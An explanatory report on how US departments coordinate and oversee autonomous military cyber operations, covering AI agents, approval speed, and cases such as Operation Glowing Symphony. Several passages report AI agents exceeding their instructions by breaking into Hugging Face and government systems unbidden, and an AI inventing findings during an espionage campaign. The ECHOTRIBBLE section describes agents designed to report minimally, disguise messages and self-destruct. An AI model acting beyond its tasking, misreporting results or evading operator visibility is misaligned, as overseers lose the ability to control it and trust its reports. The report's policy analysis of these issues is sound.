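# Interagency coordination and civilian oversight of autonomous military cyber operations

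## What autonomous military cyber operations are and who decides on them

In an autonomous military cyber operation, a country's armed forces let software choose and carry out steps in computer networks without a human approving each one. The software might evict an intruder from a base's computers, shut down a server abroad or disable a weapon's controls. Armed forces have used programs with a little of this independence for years. In 2025 and 2026 they gained AI agents, which are more capable. These programs, usually built around a large language model, take a goal and work towards it through many steps, reading the result of each before trying the next.

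Interagency coordination and civilian oversight both predate such software but now have to cover it. Governments that run cyber operations often ask several departments to review a risky proposal first, because an operation that helps the military can also expose a spy or ruin a criminal case. In democracies, elected leaders, their civilian officials and the legislature also direct and scrutinise the armed forces. Both arrangements take time, and both work best when someone can describe the operation beforehand. Most of the vocabulary comes from the United States, which has published a good deal about its own arrangements.

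### Four kinds of operation

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a short guide by Congress's research staff, lists the official American categories: offensive operations, defensive operations inside or outside the Pentagon's networks, and the routine work of building and running those networks. The list has no separate category for spying, and "defensive" can mean anything from a firewall at home to a break-in abroad. It is therefore more useful to distinguish four activities when asking who should have a say.

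Collection means copying information while leaving the system it came from in working order. One example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which no computers stopped working. Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of employees and contractors, according to *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026), an article in the online law and security journal Just Security.

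Defence inside a military's own network means patching the machines it controls, blocking attacks and removing intruders. For instance, a Pentagon tool named Tutelage monitored an unclassified military system by inspecting three million packets (small units of data) per second for attacks. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) takes that figure from a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon.

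Defensive action outside the network has the same motive as internal defence but takes place on someone else's computers. Suppose that malware on Pentagon computers is controlled from a rented server in an allied country. Blocking that server's traffic at the Pentagon's firewall is internal defence, while breaking into the server and wiping it is defensive action outside the network. The server is on another state's territory, and its owner may know nothing about the attack.

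Offensive effects are damage or disruption that a government sets out to cause when it is not stopping an attack in progress. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

A cyber effects operation is any operation that disrupts, alters or destroys data, systems or the things they control, as opposed to one that only collects information. Wiping the rented server and sabotaging the centrifuges both count. Collection can quickly turn into an effects operation, because an operator who can copy a file can often delete it with one more command. Deeks cites press reports about TURBINE, a system the National Security Agency proposed for managing potentially millions of implants (pieces of hidden software on other people's machines), both to gather intelligence and to attack. Someone who finds such an implant on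 their machine cannot be sure which purpose it serves. The two uses also conflict for the state that planted it, because an attack through hidden access usually reveals that access and so ends the spying.

### How much the software decides

Deeks treats autonomy as a continuum rather than a yes-or-no property. She borrows a working test from the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who finds no precise threshold but observes that people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot foresee the exact sequence of steps it will take to finish its task.

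Fixed automatic blocking is at the low end of autonomy. A person writes a rule, such as "drop any traffic from this address", and the software applies it to all matching traffic. The software may act a million times before anyone checks, but its operators could have predicted each action.

More autonomous software investigates and proposes a response but waits for a person to approve it. It might detect that a laptop is sending files to an unfamiliar address at night, infer that the laptop is probably infected, and draft an order to disconnect it from the network. Specialists call this approval requirement keeping a human in the loop. How much the human adds depends on whether they have the time and knowledge to disagree.

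At the high end of the autonomy scale, operators set a goal and the software works out how to reach it. Deeks places Stuxnet well up the scale and quotes a description of it as software "capable of spreading, communicating, targeting and self-updating". But Stuxnet is an awkward example, because its makers fixed in advance what it would do to the centrifuges. They could not foresee the route it would take, and the worm reached computers in several countries besides Iran. A closer precursor of today's agents is a system from the company ForAllSecure, which competed in a 2016 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It could repair a friendly computer while scanning and attacking weaknesses in its opponents' machines. In 2017, a Pentagon innovation office awarded a contract named Voltron for technology to find, patch and exploit flaws automatically. The contract described defensive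 uses, but the same system could be used for attack.

Speed and autonomy are different properties, though they are often confused. Tutelage was extremely fast but had little to decide, while an agent that spends three weeks exploring a foreign network may be slow by comparison and decide a great deal. The need to respond in milliseconds is therefore a reason to automate, but only sometimes a reason to give software discretion. The difference matters to whoever approves the operation, because an official who approves a fixed rule knows what it will do, whereas approving a goal-seeking agent means approving an aim and a set of limits and trusting the agent with the steps in between.

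People can still be responsible for what an autonomous system does. Deeks notes that designers and operators set the bounds within which it works. She worries that the system may depart from what a person would have chosen, which she thinks is more likely when the software learns in the field or encounters another side's autonomous system.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, call a system at the top of the scale a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. A HACCA conducts a cyber campaign independently from start to finish. To meet the researchers' minimum standard, described in Just Security, it must carry out an operation that would otherwise take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and a budget of at least a million dollars. They chose this threshold because they think opportunistic attacks give way at about that level to sustained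 campaigns with strategic consequences. An AI that only helps a human hacker with individual tasks does not qualify.

They wrote early in 2026 that such systems might become feasible before the end of the decade. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic had already reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an operation against about thirty targets. By the autumn of 2026, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026) described agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into Australian government computers, although nobody had instructed them to attack anything. None of these episodes was a month-long campaign, but they suggest that such systems may become feasible sooner than predicted.

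### Who has a say

Formal authority over American military cyber operations runs from the president, as commander-in-chief, through the Secretary of Defense to the military commander. The president can approve an operation personally or delegate that power. In 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump delegated additional authority over certain military cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense. The staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, command no forces. They influence decisions by running meetings, circulating proposals, collecting objections and taking disputes to the cabinet and, if necessary, to the president.

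At the Pentagon, civilian officials stand above the uniformed chain of command. They include the Secretary and the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy. Katie Sutton, who held the latter post in June 2026, told a conference that month that promising prototypes had too often failed to reach operational use (Alliance for Fort Gordon, *Cyber Innovation Warfare center will pair industry side-by-side with operators*, 2026). Part of her job is to get new tools to the people who fight with them, so civilian officials do not always act as a restraint.

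US Cyber Command plans and conducts these operations. Some of its teams track and disrupt foreign hackers who threaten the country, some support commanders in a particular region or war, and its cyber protection teams defend the military's own networks. Congress has given the command broader powers over budget, purchasing and personnel than certain other combatant commands have.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps secure the government's most sensitive systems. It belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and it shares resources with Cyber Command at Fort Meade, Maryland. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a single four-star officer in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command. Under that arrangement, one person weighs the NSA's interest in staying hidden inside a network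 against Cyber Command's interest in acting there.

The other departments have no cyber force on Cyber Command's scale, but its operations can disrupt their work. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources and, under a separate body of law, carries out covert action, meaning operations in which the United States hides its role. The State Department manages relations with the governments whose territory an operation may touch, and its diplomats have to explain the operation afterwards. The Justice Department prosecutes hackers, and its Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) gathers the evidence and hunts foreign spies inside the United States. The Treasury imposes financial sanctions, traces illicit money and has a stake in the stability of the banking system.

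Congress writes the statutes that give the agencies their powers, sets their budgets, and questions them through its armed services and intelligence committees. It does not normally vote on individual cyber operations.

Officials use the word "equity" for a department's legitimate interest that an operation could damage. Many equities can be at stake in one machine, such as the rented server in the earlier example. FBI agents may be copying the server's contents under a court order to identify the people behind the attack. The NSA may be reading the orders that pass through it. The State Department may have promised the host government a warning before any American action on its soil, and Treasury investigators may be tracing the rental payments. Wiping the server protects the Pentagon's network but could damage all of these other interests.

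Deconfliction is the narrower task of checking that one agency's operation will not disrupt another's on the same system or target. At its simplest, an agency asks whether any other is already there. Even that takes some trust, since an agency has to reveal a secret operation to protect it. Officials can learn from such a check that the FBI is on the server, but not whether the FBI's case matters more than the Pentagon's network. They also won't learn of the State Department's promise, because a promise is not an operation. Those judgements need the interagency process, in which departments review, object to and settle a proposed action.

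Autonomous software makes both harder. Officials can check a list of servers before an operation begins, but an agent that finds its own route may reach a machine that was never on the list. More broadly, Deeks argues that autonomous tools could shift deliberation and oversight away from foreign, intelligence and justice ministries and towards defence ministries. Her article is an argument about incentives and institutions, written before any military had publicly fielded agents like today's, but by late 2026 it could be compared with more concrete evidence.

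### What is in use and what the military wants

The clearest case of actual use is defensive. Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the cyber force, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the task force's method, based on remarks by the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. The task force trains each agent for a job a human would otherwise do and lets it practise in a sealed-off test environment. People check its work, retrain it and over time let it operate on the Army's portion of the Pentagon's network. The first roles included data engineers and exploitation analysts. By October the task force had "mapped out" a complete cyber protection team made up of agents, which does not necessarily mean that the team had been deployed.

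Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed yet, and that the command would loosen their restrictions step by step. He told an Army conference that one agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that a governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, and that for now a human remains in the loop for all of them. Such a board makes sense for routine work on the Army's own machines, where few outsiders have a stake, but it would be a poor substitute for the interagency process if the same agents were used abroad. Eubank also said that the command uses AI to attack networks as well as to defend them, but neither account of his remarks describes an agent carrying out an attack.

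Project Griffin is at an earlier stage. The Army wants it to become a system of agents that take in data from the Army's many network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. The Army received more than a hundred submissions and by late October had picked Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). One Army official warned that a network full of poorly secured agents gives an enemy more to attack (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*).

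Through its ECHOTRIBBLE project, Army Cyber Command wants AI agents that can move through computer networks on their own, find targets and "neutralize" them. Nobody has shown publicly that the system works yet. Sam Biddle (2026) revealed the project in The Intercept, in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, using documents that the command had circulated to possible contractors. A question-and-answer paper for the contractors, which Markovic summarises, defines "neutralize" as disabling a target permanently or temporarily, or deleting it from the system. Operators would set initial triggers for what to attack and where. The agents would then report back as little as possible, disguise any message they had to send, and destroy themselves when they had finished, ideally before the victim noticed. In one scenario, the software starts on a single laptop, finds a connected Windows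 11 PC, Apple desktop and iPad, and builds a separate version of itself to suit each.

Much of this is publicly verifiable. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, had not seen the leaked papers but found the slides with the laptop scenario on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, the Georgia non-profit that helps to run the project. The same site includes the requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The claim that attack is the programme's main purpose comes only from the leaked paper. The public record also shows that the project was at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five of them presented to an assessment team, and on 8 October the organisers chose one, with a contract still to follow. The organisers' slides had scheduled a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work, which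 was hard to believe because the winner had no contract in October.

The proposed agents' limited communication with their operators matters more for oversight than their ability to copy themselves. Experts told The Intercept that such agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. An operator who receives almost no communication from an agent is unlikely to learn that it has entered such a network, and may be unable to call it off if the FBI or an ally objects during the operation. Any consultation would have to take place before launch and cover the networks the agent might enter.

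Budget requests are a rougher guide to intentions. Cyber Command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). Congress may grant more or less. The requests are not a budget for autonomous weapons, since the command justified the increase by the need to process large volumes of data, spot malicious activity and respond faster than human operators can alone. Its then AI chief told Axios that the command spent its first dedicated AI money on trials of commercial products and on equipment that lets operators switch between models (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*).

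The command had only loose control of its own AI work in September, when it appointed a new chief AI officer. Current and former officials told Matishak that they could not say where that work was centred. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," said one, who lacked permission to speak publicly. That is one anonymous source, but others wanted the new chief to pull the scattered projects together. If the command has trouble listing its own agents, it will also struggle to describe them to the State Department or Congress.

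Some decisions about such software must be made before agencies have time to meet, but the agency that can act fastest does not bear all the consequences. In 2018, the scholars Benjamin Jensen and J.D. Work argued that giving the military quicker authority to act would not by itself resolve that tension. A government needs a way to act in time while still giving weight to the departments, allies and legislators who would live with the results.

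## When a military cyber response has to be fast

An AI agent can break into a company's network and start copying files in less time than several departments need to arrange a meeting. This is the main factual argument for letting the armed forces act quickly. But their own cyber operation may take weeks to prepare, whoever has to approve it, so the meeting may not be what delays the response. Whether faster approval would help depends on how fast the threat moves and how much of the delay comes from approval.

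### How fast intrusions have become

For at least a decade, software has defended military networks faster than people can follow. Tutelage, one such system, had on average a third of a microsecond to inspect each packet. Deeks concludes that a state whose opponents attack at such speeds must defend itself just as fast, and so must leave some decisions to software. In a targeted intrusion, however, a human hacker usually still decided where to go next, which gave defenders time while the hacker thought or slept.

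The Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of September 2025 had much less of that delay. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, several per second, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers got into only a handful of their targets. People chose the targets and otherwise stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and look around inside, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, the AI spent two to six hours on a stolen database and the human spent five to twenty minutes. Even at the top of those ranges, human review took only about 4 or 5 per cent of the time.

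The campaign shows that a fast operation can include human approval, at least when the approvers share one aim. As far as outsiders know, these operators had no prosecutor or allied government to consult. The campaign was also less efficient than its pace suggests. The AI often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Because the operators were stealing information, the case does not directly measure how quickly an AI could disable a chosen system without harming others.

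Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, produced more controlled evidence in December 2026. It ran OpenAI's models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest it had built. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models broke in without human help in every run they completed, although nobody had planted a weakness for them to find. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

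*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

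The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team probably matters most. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that such tests should include defenders who fight back, and a separate American exercise suggests why. Attackers working for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, broke into three devices at one organisation. Its security staff cut off all three within 20 minutes and forced the attackers off their planned route (eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*). But when the exercise resumed on the assumption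 that someone was already inside, the attackers still found ways to reach the most sensitive systems.

Outside the laboratory, the rise in AI-assisted attacks is recent. In September 2026, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that attacks had not risen to match the warnings about AI. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, and it warned that attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that the attacks were noisy, exploited no new kinds of weakness and were nearly all preventable with ordinary good practice. For most of these intrusions, then, the most useful fast response is for defenders to fix their own systems, which requires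 no military operation abroad.

States can also gain speed by preparing early. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, told senators in June 2026 that Chinese operators were trying to embed themselves in American critical infrastructure so that they could attack it in a crisis (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). If they succeed, they will have done the slow work of gaining access years before anyone notices an attack. A defender who starts preparing a similar attack only then will be weeks behind.

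### The stages of an operation

A military cyber effects operation has five stages. Operators gain access to the target's network, and they or their colleagues build and test a tool that will work there. Officials review the proposed operation, the operators carry it out, and someone determines what effect it had. The stages can overlap, and officials may have to approve more than once, since operators also need orders before they begin to prepare.

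James McGhee, a military lawyer who had advised the Air Force's cyber operators, explained what this means for a commander who wants to cut the power to a large area. McGhee (2016), in *Liberating Cyber Offense*, supposes that the enemy is using a power plant there. The commander could send saboteurs, call in an airstrike or fire a missile, and could probably order any of these without asking anyone more senior. A cyber operation is available only if four things are already in place:

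- an execute order, the formal instruction that starts a military operation, which covers cyber operations;
- the plant's place on a list of cyber targets;
- earlier work by cyber operators to prepare the plant's network;
- deconfliction with other agencies and possibly with allies.

The execute order and the target list concern permission, and deconfliction concerns coordination, but preparing the network is technical work that approval cannot replace. Operators have to map the network, take control of important machines and often plant hidden software for later use. McGhee writes that gaining access, probing and mapping can take weeks or months. Preparing a conventional strike takes hours or days, and sometimes minutes.

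The preparation also goes out of date. A power plant on a target list stays where it is, but its owners update, replace or turn off its computers. A server that carried military traffic last month may carry a hospital's today. Operators therefore have to keep checking a network long after they first get into it, and a plan that officials approved in March may no longer match the network by June.

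Building and testing the tool takes time for similar reasons. Planners must work out what it will do to the plant's controls and who else will lose electricity. The tool may work only once, because the victim can study it afterwards and repair the flaw it exploited. McGhee describes commanders who save such tools for a more important occasion and often keep them until they no longer work.

McGhee most wanted to shorten the review stage. If no execute order covers the operation, the commander's request goes to an interagency process in which a single objection can stop it. McGhee writes that by the time an answer comes, the request has often lost its purpose or the commander has chosen to bomb the target instead. McGhee was writing under PPD-20, the 2012 presidential directive that sent many cyber effects operations through interagency review. President Trump replaced it in 2018, so the complaint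 about review is partly out of date. The account of preparation still applies, because any attacker has to do that work.

A cyber operation may take seconds to execute, but assessing whether it worked can take much longer, and the answer may stay in dispute. Power failed during the American operation to seize Venezuela's former president Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump attributed the outages to a cyberattack. Otto (2026) recalls in *Pentagon cyber chief* that experts told the news site CyberScoop the visible physical attacks could explain the outages without any cyber operation. Assessment does not delay the effect itself, but it can delay the next operation, because a commander who does not know whether a tool worked cannot safely rely on it again. AI agents that invent results would add to the work of assessment.

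### Too few people and tools

Timothy Neslony, a retiring Air Force officer who spent two decades in offensive cyber operations and cyber policy, blames much of the delay on how the United States built its cyber force. In *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026), he describes a force of about 6,200 people in 135 teams, most of whom can only use tools that others have made. When a tool does not fit the target, which is common in a crisis, the operation stalls. Only a few dozen people can write or adapt a tool while an operation is under way. McGhee also gave a figure of 6,200 for the force the Pentagon was building in 2016, so the force's size has hardly changed in ten years.

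The cybersecurity analyst Lennart Maschmeyer holds that a cyber operation can have any two of speed, control and intensity but not all three. A rushed operation may hit the wrong system, while thorough testing and approval add days or weeks. Neslony accepts this as a description of Cyber Command's past but thinks better tools and training could remove the trade-off. Neslony bases this on personal experience with the few operators who manage all three, and there are no measurements showing that thousands of others could do the same with AI. Neslony and McGhee both want commanders to have more authority, but both say that approval alone would not make an unprepared operation fast.

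Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's civilian cyber policy chief, has also described a shortage, telling a conference on 22 September 2026 that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have". Otto reports that commanders ask for far more cyber operations than the force can carry out, eight years after the military gained wider authority to conduct them. Sutton's published remarks gave no figures, and she was arguing for more capabilities, so they do not show how large the gap is. But if the force cannot carry out every operation commanders request, faster approval will mostly lengthen the queue of approved operations.

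Rudd had similarly written in June that the teams met their readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Neslony says commanders have stopped asking for cyber support when time is short, which seems to contradict Sutton. Both could be right if most of the requests that reach the Pentagon are for operations with longer deadlines.

AI could relieve this shortage. Neslony wants the best operators to build their methods into agents that would scout networks, check access and choose tools, so that less skilled colleagues could run harder operations. That would shorten preparation, and a review that used to be a minor delay could become the longest one.

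### A time budget

The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this matters. Suppose an operation takes 60 days to prepare, which includes gaining access and building and testing the tool, then 10 days to review and one day to execute, with no overlap between stages. Now suppose AI cuts preparation to two days and execution to an hour. The table leaves out assessment, which comes after the effect.

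| Assumed case | Preparation | Review | Execution | Total | Review's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prepare, slow review | 60 days | 10 days | 1 day | 71 days | 14% |
| People prepare, fast review | 60 days | 1 day | 1 day | 62 days | 2% |
| AI prepares, slow review | 2 days | 10 days | 1 hour | about 12 days | 83% |
| AI prepares, fast review | 2 days | 1 day | 1 hour | about 3 days | 33% |

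When people do the preparation, cutting review from ten days to one shortens the total from 71 days to 62, or by about 13 per cent. A commander who needed the effect within a month would still miss the deadline. When AI does the preparation, the same cut shortens the total from 12 days to three, or by 75 per cent, and could decide whether the operation happens in time. Review may therefore have been a small part of the delay in many past operations, but it may become most of the delay as software takes over the other stages.

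The delay from review also depends on whether officials can review the plan while operators are still preparing. If they can, a ten-day review adds nothing to the wait when preparation takes 60 days, but at least eight days when preparation takes two. However, officials who review early would be judging an operation before anyone knew exactly what was on the target's network.

The two-day figure is probably too optimistic for now. The British test makes it plausible that an AI could get into some networks that quickly, but the models in the test did not have to work out whether a hospital would lose power, or show a lawyer that the tool would stop where it should. If those checks kept preparation at 20 days, a ten-day review would account for about a third of the wait. It would account for more than half if everything else took less than ten days.

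### When there are only minutes

Now suppose that an intrusion will spread through a military network in 30 minutes. Some estimates are close to this. The security company Zero Networks puts the average time to compromise at 48 minutes, according to SecurityBrief Asia, though a company in that business has an interest in making attacks look fast. Even a one-day review would finish more than 23 hours too late. Several departments cannot review each case that quickly, so the military could respond in time only with authority that officials had given beforehand.

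The need for speed is less of a problem than it sounds when the military is defending its own network. The security staff in the CISA exercise could isolate their own devices within 20 minutes because the devices belonged to their organisation, and a military defender can likewise disconnect an infected laptop without asking the State Department. Software can make some of these choices by itself. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that many current defensive agents are good at quick decisions, such as changing a firewall rule, but struggle on networks unlike those they trained on. They add that one person can set up an attacking agent with little equipment, whereas defenders have to connect theirs to many systems, test it and coordinate its use across an organisation. To respond quickly, defenders therefore have to do much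 of this work before an attack.

Action outside the network is harder. To wipe the attacker's rented server within half an hour, the military needs authority, a way into the server, and a tool that works there. Getting permission on the first day doesn't make the response fast if operators then need 60 days to get in. Neslony proposes that senior officials set the rules in advance and let the operators closest to the action decide within them. The military already does this with some airstrikes, where a specialist on the ground can call in aircraft under rules that a headquarters has set. Preclearance is an arrangement in which several departments approve a type of cyber response and its conditions before an incident.

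Some urgent requests are for intelligence collection rather than a cyber effects operation. Neslony recalls a Friday afternoon when special operations forces had about 30 minutes to find an American aid worker before her captors moved her. They wanted cyber operators to locate her. Authority to disrupt networks would not have helped with that, but operators might have found her if they already had access to a useful phone or network.

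Many incidents will last between half an hour and several weeks. An attack that lasted 15 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in the British test, would be over before a one-day review ended, but would leave time for a two-hour call between duty officers from several departments. The officers could hold that call only if defenders noticed the attack early enough and each department had someone on duty who could speak for it.

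The fastest possible response would leave people out. Deeks cites an account that the NSA developed, or at least sought, a system that would detect an attack, stop it and launch a counterattack on its own. Such a system could meet any deadline, but it would have to choose a target from very little evidence. McGhee points out that defenders may be able to see that an intrusion comes from a particular country without knowing whether its government, a criminal gang or someone else is behind it, and suggests that the best they can hope for may be to cut the attacker's link to the machines under attack. Officials who authorise even that in advance cannot know whose server will be at the other end, or which other agency may already be using it.

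## What diplomats, investigators and intelligence agencies stand to lose

A military cyber operation can work as planned and still cause another department to lose a source, an ally's goodwill or a criminal case. Each loss happens in a different way, and the military would need different information to avoid it.

### Intelligence

When someone attacks a system that an intelligence agency is monitoring, the agency usually loses its access. An owner who finds hidden software on one computer will look for it on others, so the agency may also lose access to machines that nobody attacked.

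An intelligence agency can usually foresee when a military cyber operation would end its access to a target, if it hears about the operation in time. The military cannot foresee this by studying the target, because competent spies leave few traces. It would need to know that the agency has access, how much useful intelligence that access provides, and whether the agency could learn the same things elsewhere. The agency may not want to share that much.

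In 2008, the American military dismantled an online forum that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to attract extremists and watch them. The Washington Post revealed the case in March 2010. Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board*, which is based on the Post's report, reports that extremists used the site heavily and that both governments learned a great deal from it. The military argued that the forum also put Americans in danger, and it prevailed over the CIA, which did not want to lose the intelligence.

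The attack also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, according to the Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated*. The planners therefore also lacked information about what else depended on the machines they were attacking, which they could not have learned from knowing who ran the forum.

The Lexington Institute reports that the Defense, State and Justice Departments, the CIA and the NSA all became involved in authorising the operation, although *Spy Forums*, on the specialist jihadism blog Jihadica, called the lack of coordination between the agencies "appalling". If the Institute is right, the military knew whose forum it was, so deconfliction had served its narrow purpose. The departments disagreed about whether the intelligence was worth the danger to Americans, and the CIA lost the argument.

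Outsiders cannot tell whether the CIA should have lost, because no public account gives the number of plots the forum exposed or the number of attacks its users planned there. Jihadica's writer could not establish which forum it was, since several had gone offline that year. Joseph Wippl, who spent 30 years as a CIA operations officer, was not surprised by the outcome. In Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site*, he explains that the military will always sacrifice a secret operation if American lives may be at stake. He thought the military should at least have told the Saudis, who were partners in the forum and also lost a source.

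The CIA won a similar argument soon afterwards, when General Keith Alexander, the first head of Cyber Command, wanted to block Inspire, an English-language al-Qaeda magazine. Alexander said this would help protect American troops. The CIA replied that it would expose sources and methods and cut off useful intelligence, and the government rejected his proposal. But while the Americans were debating, Britain was preparing its own operation, which delayed the publication of a bomb-making article (emptywheel's *FBI's Hacker-Informants* quotes the Post's account). If the CIA's intelligence depended on leaving the magazine alone, the British operation could still have disrupted it.

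Jensen and Work (2018) warn in *Cyber Civil-Military Relations* that a process that puts intelligence first tends to resist any action that would end collection, even though the hackers being watched may be seriously harming a company or a hospital. They want officials to weigh the lost intelligence against that harm. They also suggest a way to reduce the loss. In their hypothetical response to a Russian intrusion, Cyber Command uses up older hacking tools that no current spying operation relies on. To choose those tools, the command would need to know which ones intelligence agencies still use and on which machines.

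Cyber Command and the NSA share a leader, which helps when the intelligence operation at risk belongs to the NSA, but not when it belongs to the CIA, as it did in the Saudi case.

### Diplomacy

A cyber operation can cause diplomatic damage even when it goes as planned. Suppose operators log in to a server in Germany, delete a terrorist group's videos and leave everything else alone. The German government may still object that a foreign military altered computers on its territory without permission. It might then hesitate when the FBI next asks for help with a server there.

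The State Department is best placed to predict how a host government will react, because its diplomats know what they have promised that government and what they are about to ask of it. But they can predict this only if the military tells them where the servers are. The military needs to know who owns each server, whether the host government expects a warning, whether it would remove the material itself, and how well it keeps secrets.

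This problem was familiar by 2016. In 2008, a worm called Agent.btz got into American military networks, and the military's hackers proposed ways to neutralise it, including on computers abroad. Senior officials refused, reasoning that the worm appeared to be spying and did not justify such an aggressive response. In the debate that followed over wider military powers, one objection from other departments was that the armed forces might disrupt a friendly country's server without its consent, according to Lawfare.

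That objection led to a dispute between cabinet members over Operation Glowing Symphony. Cyber Command wanted to stop the Islamic State, or ISIS, from spreading propaganda online. Its operators obtained the passwords for the group's administrator accounts at commercial hosting services. They deleted files, including battlefield videos, and changed the passwords to lock the propagandists out. According to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, the hosting services were in about 35 countries, many of them American allies.

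In a series of White House Situation Room meetings, officials argued over whether to tell those countries first. CIA director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI director James Comey and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper thought that acting without warning could damage relationships, especially with allies. Defence Secretary Ash Carter, Joint Chiefs chairman General Joseph Dunford and Admiral Michael Rogers feared that word would leak and ISIS would move its material before the operation began. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) cites former officials who said Germany was a particular point of contention.

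Intelligence leaders were on both sides of the dispute. Rogers, who led both Cyber Command and the NSA, sided with the Pentagon, while the heads of the CIA and the wider intelligence community sided with the State Department. Comey had his own reason to care about allies, since the FBI depends on foreign police. SC Magazine's *Pentagon removed online ISIS propaganda in secret operation Glowing Symphony* notes that failing to warn an ally could harm later cyber investigations.

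A second argument was about intelligence, since closing the group's accounts could also remove a way to monitor its members. One former official described this to Volz as "a classic debate of collect vs destroy" and said that the agencies were arguing over the operation's scope, not whether to carry it out.

The government eventually warned 15 countries, and action followed in about a third, according to The Hill. If that means a third of the 15, officials risked a leak in about ten countries where no operation followed. No public evidence shows that any of the 15 tipped off ISIS.

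### What the Glowing Symphony documents add

The National Security Archive, a non-profit group at George Washington University, obtained Cyber Command's papers on the operation through freedom of information requests. Censors blacked out much of the text, but the papers show how the agencies' objections moved through the government.

*Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the dates. Planners had a concept of operations by 12 September 2016 and a notification plan on 4 November. Little of the notification plan is legible except that Israel and the Netherlands had contacts assigned to them. The military authorised the operation on 8 November, eight weeks after the concept. Planning continued throughout those weeks, so they don't show how long the disagreement delayed the operation, and Volz could not determine that either.

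U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* describes how other agencies reviewed the plan. The planners sent the concept to partner agencies, briefed the State Department by video and passed the package to the Justice Department. Agencies then entered formal objections, known as non-concurs. Commanders tried to settle these with the agencies' leaders and took those they couldn't settle to the Secretary of Defense. The deputies of the cabinet departments and then the cabinet members met several times, and the military adjusted its plan.

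The package contained four documents: the concept, a legal review, an assessment of the intelligence the government would gain and lose, and a political-military assessment of the likely reaction abroad. In principle, these cover much of what the military needs to know about spies and allies, but officials had trouble producing the political-military assessments on time. Cyber Command also found the informal meetings and briefings "extremely in-depth and time consuming", and doubted that it could repeat them for every action.

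Cyber Command had estimated that the operation would cause no collateral effects, but the operation still needed higher approval, for reasons that are redacted. The estimate was technical and did not settle whether Germany would object.

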